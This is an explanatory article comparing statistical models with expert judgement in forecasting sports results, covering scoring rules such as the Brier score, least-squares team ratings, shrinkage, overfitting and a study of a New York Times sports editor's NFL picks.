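# Statistical models versus expert judgement in forecasting sports results

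## What is being compared, and how are sports forecasts scored?

Sports forecasting means predicting, before a game, who will win, by how much, or with what probability. Some forecasters, such as sportswriters, former players, commentators and newspaper tipsters, rely on judgement. Others use a statistical model, a fixed rule estimated from past data that turns information about two competitors into a forecast. Researchers have compared the two since the 1960s, mostly in American football, partly because psychologists have long held that simple formulas predict at least as well as experts. A league season helps test that claim because it supplies hundreds of public forecasts, each with an undisputed result.

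A small contest in English soccer is an example of such a comparison. On 22 May 2009 the Premier League had ten matches left. The BBC radio programme More or Less asked David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, to forecast all ten using a method he could explain on air. He and a master's student, Yin-Lam Ng, described the exercise in *Understanding uncertainty* (2009), published in the online mathematics magazine Plus.

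Their method starts from the goals each team had scored and conceded. After 37 games, the average team had scored 46 and conceded 46. Hull City had scored 85% of that average, and Manchester United, their visitors on the last day, had conceded only 52% of it. Home teams in the league scored an average of 1.36 goals a match, so Hull's expected total was 1.36 × 0.85 × 0.52, or 0.60 goals. The same calculation for United, using the away average of 1.06, gave 2.12. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for the probability that an event with a known average rate happens a given number of times, then gives a 55% chance that Hull would not score and a 27% chance that United would score exactly twice. If the two teams' goals are independent, multiplying these gives a 15% chance of a 2–0 United win, the most likely score. The broadcast forecasts used a refined version, the best of several that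 Ng had fitted to 15 years of European results, which allows for some matches being high-scoring or low-scoring for both sides.

The model got nine of the ten results right, counting each as a win, draw or loss. Mark Lawrenson, a former Liverpool defender and the BBC's football expert, got seven.

Ten matches provide very little evidence, even with a gap that size. Only matches that one forecaster got right and the other got wrong can separate them, and with one miss against three, there were either two such matches or four. If the forecasters were equally good, the model would get both right one time in four if there were two such matches, and at least three right five times in sixteen if there were four. One of the model's nine correct forecasts was also lucky. The most likely single score for Blackburn against West Bromwich Albion was 1–1, so the forecast was recorded as a draw, and the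 match ended 0–0. But the model gave another result a higher probability than a draw. Spiegelhalter and Ng called their success "perhaps a bit lucky".

Lawrenson also did better than usual. The soccer blog Eightyfivepoints (2016) checked his picks for 1,856 later matches and found that 938, or 51%, were right. At that rate, he would get seven or more out of ten right slightly less than one time in five.

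### The general claim about formulas and experts

The argument began in clinical psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 studies that compared a formula's predictions with a professional's, on outcomes such as students' grades or patients' recovery. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did as well or better in every study, after a later correction to one of them. The formulas were often crude. In the earliest comparison, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted which of 3,000 Illinois prisoners would succeed on parole by counting how many of 21 factors were in a man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting success and much worse at predicting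 failure.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, went further and showed that a formula can beat expert judgement even without good weights. He compared three ways of predicting how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' ratings, though this figure is imprecise because it rests on only 23 of the 111 students. A regression on test scores, grades and college quality reached 0.38, and the same three items with equal weights reached 0.48. A linear model of a judge's own past predictions, which psychologists call a bootstrapping model, also usually predicted better than the judge. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing which information to use but bad at combining it.

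The standard figure for the advantage of formulas over professional judgement comes from *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), which pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl sort the same 136 studies into 64 wins for the formula, 8 wins for the professional and 64 rough ties, which the popular claim that formulas beat experts leaves out. A win required a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.

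Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the formula's success is close to a matter of logic, because these contests grade both sides on their average score over many cases. Among cases that look alike on the available data, the forecast with the best average score depends only on how often the outcome occurs, and statistics is designed to estimate such rates. Sport seems to fit this argument because it has few possible outcomes and plentiful records, and its forecasts are graded by averages. But the argument assumes that both sides have the same data and that past cases are numerous and similar enough to reveal the rates. A professional football team plays fewer than 20 regular-season games a year, with a changing line-up, and a reporter who attends practice knows things that are in no table of scores. Whether the general finding carries over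 to sport therefore has to be tested.

### Five kinds of forecaster

An expert here is anyone who publishes forecasts based on judgement, whether or not those forecasts are accurate. Polls and seedings are group judgements. In American college sport, panels of sportswriters or coaches vote to rank teams, and a committee seeds the national basketball tournament, ranking the entrants so that the strongest play the weakest first. A poll becomes a forecast when someone uses it to predict that the higher-ranked team will win, even if the voters did not mean it as one.

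*Issues in Sports Forecasting*, a survey of the field by Stekler, Sendor and Verlander (2009), describes some statistical models that simulate a baseball game one batter at a time. More often, a model gives each team a power score, or rating, which is a single number for its strength calculated from past results, winning margins and opponents. The forecast is the difference between the two teams' ratings, adjusted for home advantage.

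That allowance is there because of home advantage, the tendency of home teams to win more than half of their games. Draws obscure it in soccer. Stekler and colleagues give a typical English split of 46% home wins, 27% draws and 27% away wins, so home teams win 63% of the matches that don't end in a draw. Home advantage also supplies the most useful naive forecast, a simple rule that serves as a minimum standard. The rule is to pick the home team every time, which takes no knowledge of either team. A forecaster who cannot beat it has added nothing. Home teams won 44% of the 1,856 matches in Lawrenson's record, so his 51% put him about 7 points ahead of the rule, far more than luck would explain over that many matches.

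The remaining source of forecasts is the betting market, which is usually the most accurate. Its forecast is a price that moves as people bet. Researchers generally use the closing line, the last price before the game starts. Stekler and colleagues count the bookmakers who set the opening prices as experts, but it is better to separate them from sportswriters, because bookmakers lose money when they forecast badly and sportswriters don't.

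### Picking winners and beating the spread

The simplest task is to name the winner, and its measure is the success rate, the share of games in which the predicted winner won. Success rates are hard to compare between sports. Lawrenson's 51% is respectable for soccer, which has three possible results, but would be worthless for American football, where tossing a coin picks the winner in about half of games.

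American football bettors more often bet against the point spread, which is harder than picking the winner. The spread, or line, is the market's estimate of the margin of victory. If the home team is a 7-point favourite, a bet on it pays only if it wins by more than 7, and a bet on the visitors pays if they win, or lose by less than 7. (If the margin is exactly 7, bettors get their stakes back.) Stekler and colleagues note that the spread is the median of the distribution of possible score differences. The favourite should therefore beat an accurate spread half the time, so the chance level is 50% and the naive forecast is a coin flip. Knowing that one team is much stronger helps a great deal in picking the winner but not in betting against the spread, because the spread already accounts for it.

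A bettor must win more than half of bets against the spread to make money, because the bookmaker takes a commission. The bettor normally risks $11 to win $10, and the difference is the commission. If the bettor wins a share p of the bets, the average gain per bet is 10p − 11(1 − p) dollars, which is zero when p = 11/21, or 52.4%. A forecaster who is right 51% of the time therefore does better than chance but still loses money.

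Many models predict a margin, which can be used to pick both the winner and the team that will beat the spread. Suppose a model predicts that the home team will win by 4 when the spread favours them by 7. The prediction implies that the home team will win but the visitors will beat the spread. If the home team wins by 5, both picks are right. Researchers can also score the margin itself by the mean absolute error, the average distance in points between the predicted and the actual margin. In this game the model was off by 1 point and the spread by 2. Unlike the success rate, mean absolute error reflects how far off each prediction was. A wrong pick lowers the success rate by the same amount whether the game was decided by a last-second kick or was a rout.

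### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster can also state a probability, as Spiegelhalter and Ng did. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the games. A lower score is better.

A forecaster whose picks are right 65% of the time averages 0.35 if each pick is treated as certain, because right picks score 0 and wrong ones score 1. If the same forecaster makes the same picks but gives each a 65% probability, the right picks score (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225 and the wrong ones score 0.65² = 0.4225. The average is then 0.65 × 0.1225 + 0.35 × 0.4225, or about 0.23, even though the forecaster knows no more about sport. Someone who knows nothing about sport can score 0.25 by saying "50%" about every game, so a forecaster who only names winners has to be right more than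 75% of the time to do better.

If an event happens at a true rate q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term reflects the uncertainty of the games, which the forecaster cannot change. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so the forecast with the best expected score is the true rate, as Recht shows. Forecasting 100% when the true rate is 65% adds 0.35², or about 0.12, to the expected score.

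The Brier score cannot fairly compare a model's probabilities with a columnist's picks made without probabilities. One remedy is to convert the model's probabilities to picks and compare success rates. In *Evaluating Strange Forecasts*, Reade, Singleton and Brown (2020) had the same problem with Premier League forecasts, some of which were exact scores and some probabilities. They argued for an encompassing test, a regression that tests whether one forecast adds information to another.

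Probabilities should also be calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Of all the teams a forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% should win. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing close games from lopsided ones, for example by saying "65%" every time and being right 65% of the time. Another forecaster might say "80%" for half of the games and "50%" for the rest, and be right at exactly those rates. The overall success rate is again 65%, but the Brier score falls from about 0.228 to about 0.205.

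| Forecaster | Success rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claims certainty for every pick | 65% | 0.350 |
| Says "50%" every time | no picks | 0.250 |
| Says "65%" for every pick | 65% | 0.228 |
| Says "80%" for half of the picks, "50%" for the rest | 65% | 0.205 |

One game is almost no evidence of whether a probability was good. The model gave Hull a 9% chance of beating Manchester United. Bookmakers offered about 2 to 1 against, or 1/(1 + 2) = 33% before allowing for their commission. They rated Hull's chances higher because Hull were fighting to stay in the league, while United had already won it and were likely to rest players. The model had no information about either fact. United won, so on the question of a Hull win, the model scored better, with a Brier score of 0.008 against the bookmakers' 0.109. But even if 33% was exactly right, Hull would fail to win two times in three, and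 the model would score better each of those times.

### How much can one season show?

A forecaster's observed success rate differs from the true rate by chance. Over n games, the standard error, roughly the typical size of that difference, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. The National Football League, the American professional league, played 256 regular-season games a year from 2002 to 2020. At a true rate of 62%, the standard error over such a season is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 256), or 3 percentage points. The observed rate falls within two standard errors of the true one about 19 times in 20, so the same forecaster could be right 56% of the time one year and 68% the next with no change in skill. For ten matches and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 16 points.

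Comparing two forecasters on the same games reduces the effect of luck, because they agree on most games and those don't affect the gap between their scores. Suppose they disagree on 50 of the season's 256 games. Two equally good forecasters would split these evenly on average, and the gap between them would have a standard error of √50, or about 7 games, which is 2.8 percentage points of success rate. One would have to lead by about 32 to 18 before luck became a poor explanation. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 2,000 games, or nearly eight seasons. Adding games helps more than adding experts, because experts who pick the same favourite are all wrong when it loses.

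Luck can also make people who bet against the spread look skilled. Someone who picks by coin flip will finish a 256-game season above the 52.4% threshold about one year in five. Stekler and colleagues report on football models, built from teams' offensive and defensive statistics, whose picks against the spread would have been right 59% of the time in 1983 and 39% in 1984.

### What makes a comparison fair

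Even a large sample doesn't make a comparison fair if the expert and the model forecast different events. Grove and Meehl left out studies in which the professional and the formula predicted different cases, and some in which the professional could decline to predict. Burgess's psychiatrists had left a sizeable fraction of the prisoners undecided, presumably the difficult ones. Similarly, a tipster who publishes only his favourite picks of the week may have a high success rate because he chose easy games. To check this, the model has to be tested on the same games.

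Information is harder to equalise. Grove and Meehl accepted a study only if one side's information was the same as the other's or a subset of it. In most of their studies the professional had all the formula's data and more, so the formula's wins could not have come from better data. In sport, too, the expert usually has more information. The model may use only scores, for example, while the expert has also read the injury reports. If the expert wins, the reason may be better judgement or just the extra information. Timing, however, can put the expert at a disadvantage, since Sunday's closing line may beat a column that went to press on Thursday because it reflects three more days of news. The model also must not use anything from after the forecast date, such as ratings calculated from the full season's results.

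That last error is common in a milder form. A model estimated from a set of games will fit those games well, partly because it has been fitted to chance events in them. Stekler and colleagues describe a basketball model that added up each player's contribution to his team's wins. It ranked the teams of the 1997–98 season almost exactly as their actual records did, with a rank correlation of 0.986. This shows that the model described a finished season well, but it is not evidence about the next one. The risk of mistaking a good fit for forecasting ability grows with the number of quantities a model has to estimate. According to Dawes, regression weights need 15 or 20 observations each before they do better than equal weights, and a football model with a rating for each of 32 teams has only 8 games per rating in a season. The proper test is an out-of-sample forecast, which is a forecast of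 games that were not used to estimate the model. Spiegelhalter and Ng did this by broadcasting their forecasts two days before the matches. Stekler and colleagues found that many published sports models had never been used to forecast beyond the period of the data they were fitted to.

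## How did the first statistical models forecast football games, and how well did they do?

American newspapers printed numerical ratings of football teams long before anyone tested the ratings as forecasts. Massey (1997), in *Statistical Models Applied to the Rating of Sports Teams*, traces the practice to the 1930s and the Williamson system for college teams. In the 1970s a few engineers and statisticians began to calculate ratings by least squares, a standard method of fitting an equation to data. They could then forecast the margin of any game and compare it with the bookmakers' point spread.

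### Rating teams by least squares

The method writes one equation for each game:

home margin = home team's rating − visitors' rating + home advantage + error

The margin is negative when the home team loses. Ratings are in points, so a team rated 6 should beat a team rated 2 by 4 points on a neutral field. The error covers whatever the ratings leave out, such as a dropped pass or a gust of wind. No set of ratings can match every result, so least squares finds the ratings and home advantage that minimise the sum of the squared errors. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling, and it penalises one big miss more than several small ones with the same total. Adding 10 points to every rating would not change any forecast, so by convention the ratings add up to zero and a positive rating means better than average.

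Suppose four teams, A to D, have played five games. The last two columns of the table come from the solution below it.

| Home team | Visitors | Home margin | Fitted margin | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | +14 | +13 | +1 |
| B | C | +9 | +5 | +4 |
| B | D | +4 | +7 | −3 |
| C | A | −8 | −9 | +1 |
| D | C | −2 | +1 | −3 |

At the solution, each team's errors, counted from its own side, add up to zero. Otherwise a slightly higher or lower rating for that team would fit better. Team A beat B by 14 at home and C by 8 away. Home advantage helped A once and hurt it once, so it cancels out. If each letter stands for that team's rating, then (A − B) + (A − C) = 14 + 8 = 22. The four ratings add up to zero, so B + C = −(A + D), and the equation becomes 3A + D = 22. Team D lost to C by 2 at home and to B by 4 away, and the same steps give A + 3D = −6. Solving the two equations gives A = 9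 and D = −5.

B and C each played unequal numbers of home and away games, so home advantage, h, stays in their conditions: 4B + h = −1 and 4C − h = −15. The errors across all five games, measured from the home team's side, must also add up to zero, which gives B − C + 5h = 17. Solving these three equations gives B = −1, C = −3 and h = 3.

A and D have not met, but we can still forecast their game from their ratings. If A is at home, the forecast is 9 − (−5) + 3 = 17, so A should win by 17 points. If D is at home, it is −5 − 9 + 3 = −11, so A should win by 11.

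The ratings also correct for the strength of each team's opponents. D lost its games by an average of 3 points and C by an average of 5, yet C has the higher rating because it played A and D did not. Massey shows that a least-squares rating is a team's average margin plus the average rating of its opponents, apart from a correction for home games. D's opponents have an average rating of −2, so D's rating is −3 + (−2) = −5.

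A team can therefore win and see its rating fall. If it is forecast to win by 30 points and wins by 20, the equation counts the 10-point shortfall against it. A team can also raise its rating by running up the score against a weak opponent. Massey discusses replacing the margin with something that grows more slowly, such as its square root, or counting every win as a win by one point. But margins contain useful information. *Predictability in Major League Sports* (2026) quotes a 1997 comparison by the statistician Hal Stern on professional games from 1988 to 1993. Least-squares ratings picked 63% of winners from wins and losses alone and 65% from scores. Always picking the home team was right 58% of the time, and the oddsmakers were right 67% of the time.

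### Why ratings from few games need pulling towards the average

By the end of a season, the website *NFL Power Rankings 1945 — 2025* has 256 equations, one for each National Football League (NFL) game, which it solves to find 32 team ratings and a home advantage. Until several weeks into a season, there is usually too little data for meaningful results, according to the site.

One problem is that ratings are comparable only if a chain of opponents links the teams. After the first week of an NFL season the league consists of 16 separate pairs, so least squares cannot be used to compare a winner in one pair with a winner in another. Massey gives the example of baseball before its two major leagues began playing each other in the regular season, when ratings in one league could not be compared with ratings in the other.

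Even when the teams are linked, a single game is a very noisy measure of their strength. In the NFL games of 1971 to 1977 discussed below, even the bookmakers' forecasts missed the final margin by about 10.5 points on average, or a standard deviation of about 13 if the misses follow a bell curve. A team that wins its opening game by 20 may therefore be only a little better than average.

How much better can be estimated if one knows how much teams differ. Suppose their true strengths have a standard deviation of 6 points, and results scatter around those strengths with a standard deviation of 13. After n games against average opponents, the best estimate of a team's strength is its average margin multiplied by

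36 / (36 + 169/n)

where 36 and 169 are the squares of 6 and 13. The multiplier is 0.18 after one game, 0.46 after four and 0.77 after sixteen. The 20-point winner on opening day should get a rating of about 3.5. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. It works because the teams with the highest averages are mostly teams that have been both good and lucky, and the luck will not carry over to the next game.

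*Predictability in Major League Sports* illustrates how forecasts can suffer without shrinkage, although the paper does not draw this conclusion. It tests the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each team a positive strength based on wins and losses and sets a team's chance of winning at its share of the two teams' combined strength. The strengths came only from games already played that season, with no shrinkage, and the test covered the second halves of the 2009 to 2025 seasons. In the NFL, the model's favourites won 63.2% of the time, but its Brier score was 0.245, hardly better than the 0.250 from forecasting 50% for every game. Giving the same favourites a 63% chance in every game would have scored about 0.233.

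The most likely reason is overconfidence. The method gives a team that has won all its games an infinite strength rating, which makes its next win nearly certain. In professional basketball, where teams have played about 40 games by midseason, compared with eight in football, the same model predicted 65.2% of winners correctly and scored 0.218, better than the 0.227 that flat probabilities would have scored.

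### Stefani's and Harville's forecasts

Raymond Stefani, an American engineer, applied least squares to football forecasts in a 1977 paper. He added home advantage to the ratings in 1980, according to the literature review in West and Lamsal's *A New Application of Linear Modeling in the Prediction of College Football* (2008). A blog post, *Recreating a 1976 Least Squares Betting System in R* (2019), describes what appears to be his original system, which avoids solving simultaneous equations. To rate a team, it divides the sum of the opponents' average margins by n + 1, where n is the number of games the team has played, and adds the team's own average margin. Dividing by n + 1 instead of n makes the ratings agree exactly with least squares, home advantage aside, when every team has played every other team once. With a real football schedule the ratings are approximate, because the opponents'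 margins are not adjusted for whom those opponents played.

According to the post, the original system picked 67.7% of NFL winners. That is well above a coin toss, but the system's skill is hard to judge without knowing how often the home team or the betting favourite won the same games.

David Harville, a statistician, supplied such a comparison in 1980, along with a better model. His equation for a game looks like the earlier one, but a team now has a separate strength, or level, for each year:

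home margin = h + home team's level this year − visitors' level this year + error

Harville treated the home advantage h as a fixed number to be estimated, and the levels as random draws from a distribution with a mean of zero and a variance estimated from past results. Statisticians call an equation with both kinds of quantity a mixed linear model. Treating the levels as random produces the shrinkage automatically, because the model weights the results by how much teams differ relative to how much single games vary.

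His other addition connects the years. Each team's level follows a first-order autoregressive process:

level this year = ρ × level last year + a random change

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.75, a team that was 8 points better than average last year is expected to be 6 points better this year and, if nothing else is known, 4.5 points better the year after. The model can therefore forecast opening day, before any games have been played in the new season. New results gradually outweigh old ones as the season goes on. In *Model-Based Prediction in General*, Harville (2018) estimated ρ at 0.75 for the strongest group of college teams, using a later version of the model whose average error was 12.6 points, against 12.3 for the betting line.

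To forecast a weekend's games, a forecaster estimates h, ρ and the two variances from earlier results and uses them to combine every past margin into a current level for each team. The forecaster then subtracts the away team's level from the home team's, adds the home advantage, and repeats the process the following week with the new scores. The model uses no information about injuries, weather or travel. It also assumes that a team's level is constant within a season, so if the quarterback breaks his arm in October, the team's rating falls only as the bad results come in.

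Harville's model, which used only the scores of past games, forecast 1,320 NFL games from 1971 to 1977 almost as accurately as the bookmakers did. Its forecasts missed the actual margin by an average of 10.68 points, compared with 10.49 for the bookmakers' forecasts. Stekler and colleagues report that the model's favourites won 70% of the time and the bookmakers' favourites 72%.

It is not certain that the bookmakers were better. On any one game, the model's error and the bookmakers' error cannot differ by more than their forecasts do. If the forecasts typically differed by 4 points, the gap of 0.19 points has a standard error of at most 4/√1320, or 0.11. The bookmakers' lead is then about 1.7 standard errors, which luck could produce. However, both measures favour the bookmakers, and so do later comparisons. Stern's least-squares ratings trailed the oddsmakers by two percentage points. The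 Bradley–Terry model in the 2026 study trailed by six, at 63.2% against 69.5%, but it does not use margins, earlier seasons or home advantage.

Harville counted a tie as half a correct forecast. This lowered his model's success rate relative to studies that leave ties out, because the model averaged 70% and a tie earned only 50%. If 2% of the games were tied, leaving them out would raise the rate from 70% to 70.4%. Stekler and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the half credit, together with the larger number of ties in those seasons, helps explain why his success rates are higher than those in later studies. A simpler possibility is that there were more mismatches in the 1970s, which would have made winners easier for everyone to pick.

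Shrinkage can also inflate estimates of home advantage. Karl (2018), in *Avoiding Bias Due to Nonrandom Scheduling When Modeling Trends in Home-Field Advantage*, found that mixed models do this when the schedule is not random. If strong teams tend to host weak ones, shrinkage understates the difference between them, and the model attributes part of the remaining margin to the home field. Ordinary least squares does not have this bias, but its ratings are less steady. The bias is probably worse in college football, where strong programmes can pay weak ones to visit, than in a professional league that sets the schedule for its teams.

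### Early studies of judgement

Researchers had begun to study human football forecasts before the first statistical models appeared. Pankoff (1968), in *Market Efficiency and Football Betting*, used the NFL seasons from 1956 to 1965 to ask whether the betting line was a good forecast and whether anyone could beat it. To test the line, he regressed the actual margin on the point spread. An unbiased spread should give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, and the results were consistent with that.

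He then looked for what he called superior analysts, experts who could consistently pick the right side of the spread. According to Stekler and colleagues, the experts' success rates ranged from 48% to 56%. A bettor paying the usual commission has to win 52.4% of bets to break even, so the best experts would have made money. But the threshold may have been higher at the time. Spinosa (2014) notes in *Testing the Efficiency of the NFL Point Spread Betting Market* that bookmakers once charged commissions as high as 20%. At that rate, a bettor risks $12 to win $10 and has to win 12 bets in 22, or 54.5%, to break even.

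Spinosa describes Pankoff's result as some evidence that superior analysts exist. The range alone is weak evidence, because the best of several forecasters will look good even if none has any skill. If five people each made 200 picks by tossing a coin, the best and the worst would finish about 8 percentage points apart on average, the same gap as in Pankoff's range of 48% to 56%. Luck less easily explains why the middle of that range is 52% instead of 50%. To settle the matter, we would need to know whether the same experts stayed on top in new seasons.

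For a study published in 1971, Robert Winkler asked staff and students at Indiana University for probability forecasts of college and professional games in 1966 and 1967. The consensus forecast did better than the average individual, an early example of the benefit of averaging. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, averaging guarantees some benefit whenever forecasters disagree. Suppose one person gives the home team a 90% chance and another gives it 50%, for an average of 70%. If the home team wins, their scores are 0.01 and 0.25, averaging 0.13, while the consensus scores 0.09. If the home team loses, they average 0.53 and the consensus scores 0.49. The consensus is better by 0.04 either way, and this advantage depends only on how much the two people disagree.

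The consensus may still do worse than the best individual or a model. Winkler's forecasters also did not publish forecasts, so they were not experts in the sense used here, and his results are better evidence about combining opinions than about what a sportswriter knows.

### A regression that stopped working

In 1985 Richard Zuber, John Gandar and Benny Bowers described a model that seemed to beat the point spread, which Harville's had not. They used a regression to predict the margin from the teams' playing statistics, whereas Harville had rated teams from scores. According to Spinosa, they estimated the model on the first half of the 1983 NFL season and used it to bet against the spread in the second half, winning 58.8% of the bets, which is very profitable at the standard commission.

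Sauer, Brajer and colleagues (1988) challenged the result in *Hold Your Bets*. The model made no profit on games outside the original season, and its success rate for 1984 was 39%. They also found that adding the model's forecasts to the point spread did not improve predictions of the margin.

Zuber's group also reported that in 15 of the season's 16 weeks, they could not reject the hypothesis that the point spread was unrelated to the final margin. Sauer and colleagues attributed this to testing each week separately. A week had only 14 games, and in a sample that small even a useful forecast will often be statistically indistinguishable from a useless one.

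Models like this, which have been fitted partly to luck, are said to be overfitted. The effect is easy to calculate for least-squares ratings. Suppose that forecasts from perfect ratings would typically miss NFL results by 13 points. Halfway through a 256-game season, the method has to estimate 32 free quantities from 128 results (31 ratings, since the last follows from the others, and the home advantage). The fitted ratings will typically miss those 128 results by 13 × √(1 − 32/128), or 11.3 points, which is better than perfect ratings would do only because they have been fitted partly to the luck in those games. On new games they will typically miss by about 13 × √(1 + 32/128), or 14.5 points. The four-team example above is an extreme case, with four free quantities estimated from only five games, so its small errors are almost no guide to how well it would forecast a sixth.

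Adding team statistics increases the risk, because there are so many to choose from. Ten statistics with no connection to the result will still "explain" about 9% of the variation in 112 games, on average. Such equations can also be fragile. West and Lamsal fitted six statistics to 88 college bowl games, which are played after the regular season. When they removed two games with an unusually strong influence on the fit, the share of the variation explained rose from 16% to 22%. The final equation predicted that a team with a better record of winning the ball and keeping it would do worse, other things being equal.

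The football regressions fit suspiciously well. Stekler and colleagues report that they explained 73% to 81% of the variation in margins. If NFL margins have a standard deviation of about 15 points, a forecast that typically misses by 13 explains only a quarter of the variation. The regressions presumably did so much better because they included the yards and turnovers from the same games they were explaining. A forecaster doesn't have those numbers before kick-off and has to substitute averages from earlier games.

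Jacobs, Kozlowski and Shotland (1982), in *The Problem on Predicting the Outcomes of National Football League Games*, measured how consistent points and yards, both gained and allowed, were from week to week for all 28 teams over two seasons. They found low consistency, which limits any forecast built on these statistics, even if the equation fits past games well.

Overfitting is not the whole explanation. The model was estimated on the first half of the 1983 season and achieved its 58.8% success rate on the second half, so this was already an out-of-sample test. But the half-season had only 112 games, which gives the success rate a standard error of at least 4.7 points, so random picks could have done nearly as well. Overfitting also doesn't explain the 39% in 1984. A model that has learned only noise should still win about half of its bets, and the two rates average 49%, so 1984 was probably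 unlucky in much the same way that 1983 was lucky.

In his thesis, Massey called the evidence that statistical models beat the point spread "convincing", citing a test in which a model by Mark Glickman and Hal Stern won 65 of 110 bets on NFL games, or 59%. The success rate and sample size are almost the same as in the 1983 result. Bets chosen by coin flip would win at least 65 times out of 110 about 3.5% of the time. That makes the result impressive for a single model chosen in advance, but less so when many researchers are testing models and the successful ones get the attention. Stekler and colleagues describe another model, by Dana and Knetter, that was right less than half of the time.

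A test of a model can mislead if it includes games used to fit the model. The 2019 blog post reports that its regression picked 65.8% of winners in the games used to fit it and 70.3% out of sample, and calls this curious. The difference arose because the code fits the model to the first 80% of the games and tests it on the last 80%, so about three quarters of the test games had already been used in the fitting.

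Harville's model was much less exposed to these problems. It had only four general quantities to estimate, it shrank the team levels, and its test covered seven seasons. Harville also made a more modest claim, that the model came close to the bookmakers.

None of these studies compared a model with published experts on the same games. Harville, Stern and Zuber's group compared models with the betting market, Pankoff compared experts with the market, and Winkler compared people with one another. Pankoff's experts and Harville's model cannot be compared indirectly through the market either, because the experts picked against the spread in 1956 to 1965, while Harville forecast winners and margins in the 1970s and did not report how his forecasts would have done against the spread.

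## Did a newspaper's sports editor beat the ratings printed in his own paper?

A few weeks into each NFL season in the 1990s, The New York Times began printing a power score for every team, produced by a statistical model. One of the newspaper's sports editors published his picks at almost the same time as the scores, several days before the games. *Predicting the outcomes of National Football League games* (Boulier and Stekler, 2003) collected both for the seasons from 1994 to 2000. Unlike the earlier studies, it compares an expert and a model forecasting the same games, 1,212 in all.

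The editor did slightly worse than both his own paper's ratings and a rule of always picking the home team. He picked the winner 59.7% of the time, while the team with the higher power score won 60.8% of the games and the home team won 61.1%. The betting market's favourite won 65.8%, excluding 17 games that had no favourite. The market had some advantage because its forecasts date from the day of the game or the day before.

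### What went into the ratings

The newspaper had rated college teams by computer since 1979, and Boulier and Stekler report that it used an identical system for the professionals. The system considers who won, by how much, where, and how good the opponent was. According to a note The New York Times (2001) printed with its college ratings, the best team gets 1.000 and every other team gets a percentage of that. Recent games count more than earlier ones, and the calculation scales down runaway scores. In that week's table, Nebraska had won by an average of 30.3 points but was rated 0.982, just behind U.C.L.A., which had won by an average of 17.4 against better opponents.

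The system starts every season with all teams rated equally, so the newspaper didn't print any ratings until the teams had played at least four games. The system also leaves out a lot of information. In The New York Times, Marjorie Connelly, a staff editor, gave the examples of a great quarterback and a team that always starts slowly and then improves. The sports editor could consider such things as well as the ratings themselves, so he should have had better information.

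The ratings were similar to those from other published systems. In the last week of the 1999 season, their rank correlations with seven other systems ranged from 0.83 to 0.97.

Picking the higher-ranked team and picking the home team worked equally well. The two rules agreed in the 48.3% of games where the higher-ranked team was at home, and the published totals imply that this shared pick was right about 73% of the time. In the other games the higher-ranked team was visiting, and it won about half of them. The sample therefore had nearly 600 fairly easy games and just over 600 in which strength and home advantage roughly cancelled out. To do much better than 61%, a forecaster has to predict which higher-ranked visitors will win.

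### Turning power scores into probabilities

One clue is how much stronger the visitors are. The higher-ranked team won 54% of the time when the two teams were no more than three places apart in the ranking, and 78% of the time when they were at least 20 places apart.

To combine the size of the gap with home advantage, Boulier and Stekler used a probit model, a type of regression for outcomes that either happen or don't. An ordinary regression could give a team a 110% chance of winning. A probit avoids this by first adding up the evidence into a number, z, and then converting z into a probability. For the higher-ranked team, the estimates from all seven seasons are

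z = −0.2750 + 1.0905 × (gap in power scores) + 0.6268 × (1 if it is at home, 0 if it is away)

The probability of winning is the share of a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 that lies below z. A z of 0 means 50%, and a z of 1 means 84%.

Suppose one team has a power score of 0.900 and its opponent has 0.600, a gap of 0.3. If the better team is at home, z is −0.2750 + 0.3272 + 0.6268 = 0.679, and its chance of winning is 75%. If it is away, z loses the home term of 0.6268 and falls to 0.052, and the chance is 52%.

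If the visitors are ranked higher, z is zero at a power-score gap of 0.2750/1.0905, or about 0.25, and it is always positive for a higher-ranked home team. Used to pick winners, the model therefore picks the home team unless the visitors' power score is more than 0.25 higher. The average gap between opponents was 0.245, so it picks the home team in most games.

Boulier and Stekler made out-of-sample forecasts by fitting the model to the first week of games with power scores and forecasting the second week. They then added the second week's results, refitted the model to forecast the third, and so on to the end of the season. The model picked the winner in 61.8% of the 1,122 games forecast this way, compared with 60.0% for the editor, 60.8% for the home-team rule and 60.7% for the ranking. The market picked the winner 64.9% of the time, again excluding games without a favourite.

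The test probably put the model at a slight disadvantage. Boulier and Stekler estimated it afresh each season, so the first forecasts of a season depended on three coefficients estimated from about 13 games. They found no sign that the coefficients changed from one season to the next, so a forecaster in 1999 could reasonably have used the five earlier seasons as well.

The model looks much better than the editor on the Brier score, where lower is better, with 0.234 against his 0.400, but mainly because his picks are scored as if he had given each a 100% probability. If each pick had carried a 60% probability, he would have scored 0.240, so the model was barely ahead on this measure too. Giving every home team 61% would have scored 0.238, and giving every betting favourite 65% would have scored 0.228, better than the model. These percentages benefit from hindsight, but only slightly, since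 a success rate of about 60% was no surprise for football forecasters.

### Did the editor know anything the ratings left out?

An expert can be right less often than a model and still have useful knowledge. Suppose an editor overrates famous teams but is quick to notice when a quarterback is injured. His picks might be less accurate than the ratings, but someone who used both his picks and the ratings could forecast better than someone who used the ratings alone.

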